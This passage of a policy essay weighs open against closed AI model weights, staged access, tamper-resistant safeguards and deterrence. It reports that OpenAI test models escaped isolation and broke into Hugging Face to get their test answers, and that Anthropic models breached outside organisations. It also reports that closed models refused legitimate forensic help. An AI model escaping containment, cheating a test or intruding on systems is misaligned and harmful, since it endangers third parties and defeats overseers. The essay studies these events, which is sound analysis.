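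A temporary delay can also become permanent. In June an Anthropic manager told Axios there was no clear timeline for a standard programme of vetted access. The company opened a broader programme in October, but Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) confirms that its generally available models still block most cybersecurity work. Developers restrict a model because it can help attackers, and that reason doesn't go away with time. Exclusivity may also be profitable. But once open-weight models offer a similar ability, criminals can download one, and the restriction mainly inconveniences honest customers. The convention for disclosing software flaws avoids this problem by setting a deadline in advance. Developers could likewise name a date, or an event such as the release of a comparable open-weight model, after which they must widen access or publicly justify the delay.

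Finally, an announcement can show rivals where to look. The joint statement revealed that the weaknesses exist, that they are mathematical and that AI models can find them. It also revealed that they do not affect the post-quantum standards. Those standards replace older public-key methods, so a rival can guess that the older methods are the place to start. Flerov drew a similar conclusion about the atomic bomb from much less information.

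Silence would have kept rivals ignorant for longer, but it would also have kept most defenders ignorant. Governments can't move millions of organisations to new cryptography in secret, and the NSA's call for a faster switch was itself a strong hint. The companies could still have said less, for example by not revealing that both had succeeded. That detail makes the warning more convincing to sceptical managers, but it also shows rivals that the search is worth funding.

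## Does spreading a capability protect better than concealing it?

Under staged access, a developer chooses which defenders get a capability first. Supporters of open weights would give it to all defenders at once and accept that attackers will get it on the same day. They expect defenders to gain more, because there are more of them and they can share what they learn. Security engineers had a similar argument twenty years ago about whether companies should publish their source code.

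### Anderson's tie

Advocates of open-source software said public code was safer because more people could find and repair its flaws. Opponents said attackers could read it too. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, argued that under ideal conditions the two effects cancel out.

He began with how testing improves a program. Testers find the most obvious flaws first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. After t hours of testing and repair, the chance of finding another flaw in the next hour is roughly:

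> K / t

After t hours of testing, new flaws turn up at a rate of K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. They therefore turn up half as often after 10,000 hours as after 5,000.

Suppose the company hides the source code, which makes each flaw λ times harder to find. Attackers get only 1/λ as much out of every hour. But the people testing the program have the same handicap, so their t hours do the work of t/λ and leave more flaws behind. An attacker's chance of finding one in the next hour is:

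> (1/λ) × K / (t/λ) = K / t

The λ cancels, so it makes no difference whether the code is open or closed.

Anderson wanted to identify the conditions that decide whether openness or secrecy protects better. The two protect equally well only when a system has many independent flaws, testers search at random, and owners repair each flaw as soon as somebody finds it. In practice, IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them, and many customers delayed installing repairs for fear of breaking something.

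Having many users doesn't guarantee much testing either. When Anderson wrote, people were reporting about fifty security flaws a year in each of Windows and Linux, even though Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and, by his formula, should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. Hostile testers may also work harder than friendly ones. In the early 1990s, students in Germany who couldn't legally get the Sky television channel that showed Star Trek worked hard to break its encryption.

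Attackers have a large advantage when a program has many flaws that are each very hard to find. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one flaw and can expect to find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will repair about 1,000 flaws, with only about a one in 1,000 chance that the attacker's flaw is among them. Anderson compares attackers to bandits in the Wild West, who can all ride to the same bank while the sheriff's men have to guard every bank.

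Anderson was writing about published code, but his formula also suggests what happens when somebody publishes a better tool for finding flaws in code. Suppose a program has had 10,000 hours of testing, and a new AI model makes each hour of searching ten times as productive for both attackers and defenders. When the model comes out, attackers find flaws ten times as fast as before, because all the earlier testing used the weaker method. Defenders need another 9,000 hours with the new model to bring the rate back to its earlier level. A tool that helps both sides equally can therefore still hurt defenders at first, which is a good argument for giving it to them first.

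Anderson also assumed that outsiders do most of the testing. A company might pay dozens of people to search its source code before a release, but tens of thousands of customers would then test the program without seeing the code. AI may have reversed this balance, because a company can now run thousands of cheap searches on code it never publishes, while attackers can study only the finished program. If the company does most of the effective testing, closed software is more secure than open software.

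### Weaknesses without a patch

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) argue that publishing AI research can either reduce misuse or make it easier. The outcome depends partly on whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can use it to protect themselves adequately. Disclosing software flaws often works well because one repair can protect millions of machines, but disclosure helps defenders less when the weakness is in society.

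If someone invents a program that can imitate anyone's voice from a short recording and publishes it, banks can stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. But a grandfather who gets a call from what sounds like his grandson has to learn to doubt familiar voices, and he will then doubt some genuine calls as well.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software with knowledge about pathogens and nuclear weapons. Knowing how to build a nuclear weapon does very little to help a city withstand one. Scientists in those fields therefore have more reason for secrecy than people who work on software.

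It is hard to give one answer for AI, because a single model may be able to repair programs, imitate people and advise on laboratory work. A developer that publishes the weights releases all these abilities together, which may be beneficial overall in one field and harmful in another.

### The open letter

On 24 July 2026, NVIDIA and other technology companies signed an open letter that applied the case for open-source software to AI. Microsoft organised it, and 235 companies had signed by the time of Willison's *Open letters about AI development*, including OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed. The signatories want open models to handle most everyday work, but they don't ask every developer to publish everything and would reserve the most powerful models for the hardest problems.

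Their main security argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable abilities to detect, rehearse and respond to attacks. They add that many teams can find an open model's weaknesses and develop safeguards. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't see, and each one becomes a single point of failure for a country that relies on only a few.

When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and customers who depended on them had to find replacements. No government order could have switched off a model that those customers were running on their own machines.

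The claim about many examiners is weaker. Anderson warned that a system's security depends on the scrutiny it actually gets, and open models have often had little before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing before release how dangerous the model became when deliberately retrained for harm. Government institutes have since tested others, such as Kimi K3, but usually after the weights were public.

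Finding a flaw in a published model also doesn't remove the flaw. The signatories admit that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Ordinary users of a program install the new version because they want its security flaws repaired, but a criminal who uses a model because it will help with crimes has good reason to keep the old one. Criminals, the users who matter most here, therefore don't meet Anderson's condition that owners repair flaws as soon as somebody finds them.

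### Amodei's answer

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic within days that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Banning Chinese models in American businesses would not address his main fear, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army. The ban would also do little to stop terrorists, who are unlikely to operate through legitimate American businesses.

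He disagreed with the signatories about who benefits from broad access, and thought it at least as likely that attackers would gain more than defenders. In biology, for example, he said a sufficiently capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years even if everything went well.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, goes further in its newsletter issue *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. It says that the balance generally favours attackers, citing the time it takes to develop a vaccine. The example is convincing for pathogens but doesn't support a general rule. In software, a defender can sometimes repair a flaw in a day, and several experts expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run.

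Amodei proposed mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with exemptions for weaker ones such as those from universities and start-ups. The letter's signatories also favour rigorous evaluation and protections tied to demonstrated harms. Amodei and the signatories could agree if a laboratory demonstration counts. If the harm first has to happen in the real world, it will be too late to recall the weights by the time anyone can demonstrate it.

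If a model fails the test, its developer could still sell a closed version behind filters or give it only to selected users, but could do neither with open weights. The same test might therefore allow a closed model and block an open one with identical abilities. In effect, this would ban the most capable open models, though based on evidence about each one. The rule would also favour Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, just as NVIDIA gains from open models because their users need chips.

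Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, and Americans could download one that had never gone through an American test. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it too would suffer from a pandemic. That is plausible, but the proposal depends on China's cooperation.

### Waiting for the first disaster

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls himself neutral on open-weight AI. He doubts it can last, because he expects criminals to eventually do something terrible with it, but he wouldn't spend political effort on restricting it now. He thinks the public is very reluctant to prepare for a threat but eager to react, perhaps overreact, once the first damage appears, so people worried about AI should save their influence for dangers that give no early warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides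 its intentions until it can win.

He expects hacking to give plenty of warning. Criminals would cause billions of dollars in damage, and governments would then ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. He is more worried about bioterrorism, but notes that most such attacks by individuals and groups have killed nobody. AI will make these attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and he thinks one small AI-assisted attack would be enough to bring a ban.

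Alexander raises the best objection himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempted attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. If that period lasts two years and attempts come once every five years on average, the chance of no warning is 67%. He replies that AI would probably also make attempts more frequent. If they came once a year, the chance of no warning would fall to 14%, which is still high when the next attack could kill millions. These rates are invented, but the argument works only if attempts become several times as common before any of them is very deadly.

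A ban after the first attack would also come too late to stop models already published. It could stop later, more capable ones, but only if the countries where companies make them joined in. Alexander's strategy is therefore much safer for hacking, where the damage from published models is limited and defenders can recover, than for biology.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An accident was already testing some of these arguments ten days before the date on the letter. OpenAI was measuring the upper limit of several of its models' hacking ability, so it left off many of the safeguards that protect its public products. The models were meant to work in isolation, but they got onto the internet, inferred that the company Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke into its systems to get them without any human telling them to.

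Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and datasets for other people. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company's AI-based monitoring detected an intrusion that had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models on its site. It could tell that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered the system or who was responsible.

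The attackers had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face first gave the log to leading closed models through their commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, because real attack commands look the same whether an attacker or an investigator sends them. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company.

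OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. It first blamed GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August after a longer investigation, says that an internal research model of about the same scale as Sol carried out most of the attack. OpenAI's alarm didn't go off until 19 July, three days after the victim had gone public.

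Supporters of open models saw this as a vindication. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders in an emergency need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the safeguards had impaired the defence. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that closed-model companies had presented open models as the danger and their own guarded models as the protection, yet in this case a closed model attacked, other closed models refused to help, and an open model assisted the defence.

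### What one incident can prove

The incident shows that keeping weights secret doesn't by itself keep a model from doing harm outside the company, and that safeguards on closed models can obstruct legitimate defenders when they most need help. The first problem wasn't unique to OpenAI. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed test systems, as early as April.

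The incident is weaker evidence against the safeguards in customers' versions, because those safeguards were off. OpenAI later estimated that its normal ChatGPT setup makes a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. It also said its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both estimates may be optimistic, because OpenAI made them already knowing what to look for.

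Providers can also reduce the refusals without publishing the weights, by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI has a programme that does this, and it admitted Hugging Face after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might not have needed GLM-5.2. But a defender in such a programme still has to send sensitive logs to somebody else, and can lose access if the provider or a government changes its mind. Hugging Face advised having a capable model vetted and ready on one's own machines before an attack. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

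This case only partly supports the letter's claim that defenders need comparable models. GLM-5.2 was good enough to reconstruct the attack, even though the UK AI Security Institute estimated that it was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. But sorting through 17,000 events is easier than breaking into a company, and a defender who has to find unknown flaws before an attacker does may need a better model. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* also describes "suggestive but inconclusive" evidence that GLM-5.2's makers improved it with the reasoning of American closed models.

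OpenAI's response also shows a benefit of closed weights. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and cut off its researchers' access. It could not have done so with a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, and any of them could have repeated the attack on purpose. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon.

Nobody seems to have counted both the attacks that open models make possible and the ones they help to stop, so it is unclear whether they help defenders on balance. The British agency that reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks in November said that some attackers were using cheap open-weight models, so there are cases on both sides. Hugging Face was also an unusually well-equipped victim, with its own chips and AI specialists, whereas a small hospital might have nobody who could run GLM-5.2.

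Within weeks, members of Congress had introduced two bills that fit Alexander's prediction of a reaction. The Center for AI Safety says one would let the government suspend models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, and the other would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Developers could not shut down copies on other people's computers.

### Can safeguards survive publication?

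The choice between open and closed models would matter less if a published model kept refusing dangerous requests however users modified it. Fine-tuning can remove those refusals, so researchers have looked for tamper-resistant safeguards that would make removal almost as expensive as training a new model.

Unlearning, which tries to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge, has not held up well so far. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that such methods have tended to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that a small amount of further training, even on unrelated material, can bring it back. Users can also supply the missing knowledge in their questions, and a capable model can then reason with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the best unlearning methods withstand only several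 hundred steps of hostile training, each step being one small adjustment of the weights; a determined attacker can run far more.

Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. A study by O'Brien and colleagues suggested that this makes a model considerably harder to misuse. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that result. Its experiments produced the same apparent resistance with little effort in a model trained on unfiltered data, by changing only the mathematical form in which the weights are written. The resistance in the earlier study may therefore have had little to do with the missing knowledge. Filtering can still mean that an attacker has to find more information elsewhere, but a developer shouldn't count on it to stop someone who retrains the model.

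Closed models can be dangerous too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers very cheaply removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, and it argues that restricting open weights does not fix this weakness. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users jailbreak closed models. But the developer of a closed model can inspect the examples a customer sends for fine-tuning, refuse them, or close the service.

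A developer that publishes weights should therefore assume that some users will run the model without its refusals, and test it in that form before release. The Singapore Consensus recommends this worst-case test. Amodei's proposal would have to include it too, or an open model could pass because of safeguards that users can remove.

### Fortresses, airfields and submarines

Military planners have long had to choose between keeping valuable things, such as planes, at one heavily guarded base and scattering them across many sites so that no single attack destroys them all. A closed model in a secure data centre resembles the single base, and open weights resemble the scattered sites.

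Spreading copies of a capability protects its owner's use of it but makes it harder to keep others from using it. Suppose an enemy has an independent 1% chance of getting into any one site. If ten sites each hold a copy of a model, the chance that the enemy destroys all ten copies is practically zero. But the chance that it gets into at least one site and copies the model is almost 10%, and with 100 sites it is 63%.

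Dispersal therefore protects well against outages, sabotage and extortion. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig found ransomware aimed at companies' trained AI models, which are expensive to replace and may have no backup, according to Forlini. Criminals can't hold a model to ransom if anyone can download it again. The letter's argument about single points of failure is strong for the same reason, but it doesn't address concerns about what a terrorist could do with a copy.

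Missile submarines combine dispersal with concealment. A navy divides its missiles among several submarines hidden in the ocean, so an enemy that finds one still doesn't know where the others are. The nearest equivalent in AI is staged access, in which a limited number of defenders get the capability and use it out of the attackers' sight. Each defender can also have its own hidden alarms, so a thief who learns to avoid one defender's alarms gains little against another's.

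The comparison with submarines has two problems. First, a thief who copies the weights from one holder gets everything the others have, whereas an enemy who captures a submarine gets only that submarine. Staged access is safer if the selected defenders use the model through a guarded service and never hold the weights. Second, hidden things can all lose their protection together. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI might make the ocean "transparent" by revealing where nuclear submarines are, and might find mobile missile launchers on land. A fleet that had been safe for decades could become vulnerable within months. Many companies could also become vulnerable together if they guard their secrets with the same encryption method or chips.

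### Threatening the thief

Submarines protect a country mainly because they can strike back. Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence for AI too, in a form they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance with superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Each state knows this and so has less reason to try. They believe the major powers are already in this position, since data centres are fairly easy to damage.

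Under this plan, secrecy has a narrower purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues want weights strongly protected to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states, and rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain the major powers. This division makes sense because a terrorist group may have no data centre to threaten. The plan doesn't work if the most dangerous models have open weights, because nobody can sabotage thousands of copies in unknown places.

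The threat works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is harder than the plan assumes. A state may miss a real bid for dominance, or mistake harmless work for one and attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that powerful states would be tempted to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance anyway, so it is better to agree on measures that make the situation stable. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest greater transparency about data centres, clear steps of escalation, and building data centres far from cities.

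Better security could make deterrence less stable, so a state can't assume that every improvement in secrecy makes it safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be much more dangerous. The windowless, shielded and disconnected enclaves of the SL5 proposal would be harder for rivals to watch and to disrupt quietly. Security against theft need not prevent sabotage, though, because a building from which nobody can copy the weights may still depend on a power line that a saboteur can cut. Governments could also allow limited inspection without revealing the weights.

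Deterring ordinary theft is a separate and difficult task, because the victim may never notice the theft. Suppose stolen weights are worth $500 million to a foreign state, and the victim has a one in five chance of discovering the theft and identifying the thief. To deter the theft, the threatened penalty would have to cost the thief more than $2.5 billion. Gekker and colleagues want the United States to work out graded responses to theft, sabotage and pressure on AI staff. They note that no government office is currently responsible for this.

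### How each strategy fails

These strategies differ in how much warning they give before they fail, and in whether anyone can repair the damage.

| Strategy | Typical failure | How suddenly | Can anyone reverse it? | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard a closed model in one place | A spy copies the weights | In days or weeks, perhaps unnoticed for years | No | The owner at first, then anyone the thief attacks |
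| Guard a closed model in one place | The model attacks outsiders, as OpenAI's did | Within days | Partly: the developer can shut the model down | Whoever the model attacks |
| Rely on a few closed services | A provider or government cuts off access | Overnight | Yes, when service resumes | Customers, including defenders in an emergency |
| Publish the weights | Criminals use the model for hacking | Gradually, with warnings | The weights stay public, but victims can repair many systems | The least prepared organisations |
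| Publish the weights | Someone uses the model to start a pandemic | Possibly without warning | No | Everyone, including people who never used AI |
| Give selected defenders early access | Attackers get a similar model before others have prepared | Over months | Partly: defenders can go on repairing systems | Organisations outside the programme |
| Deter rival states | A state misjudges a rival's project and attacks it | In a crisis, within hours or days | Data centres can be rebuilt, but an escalating war may not stop | Both countries and their neighbours |
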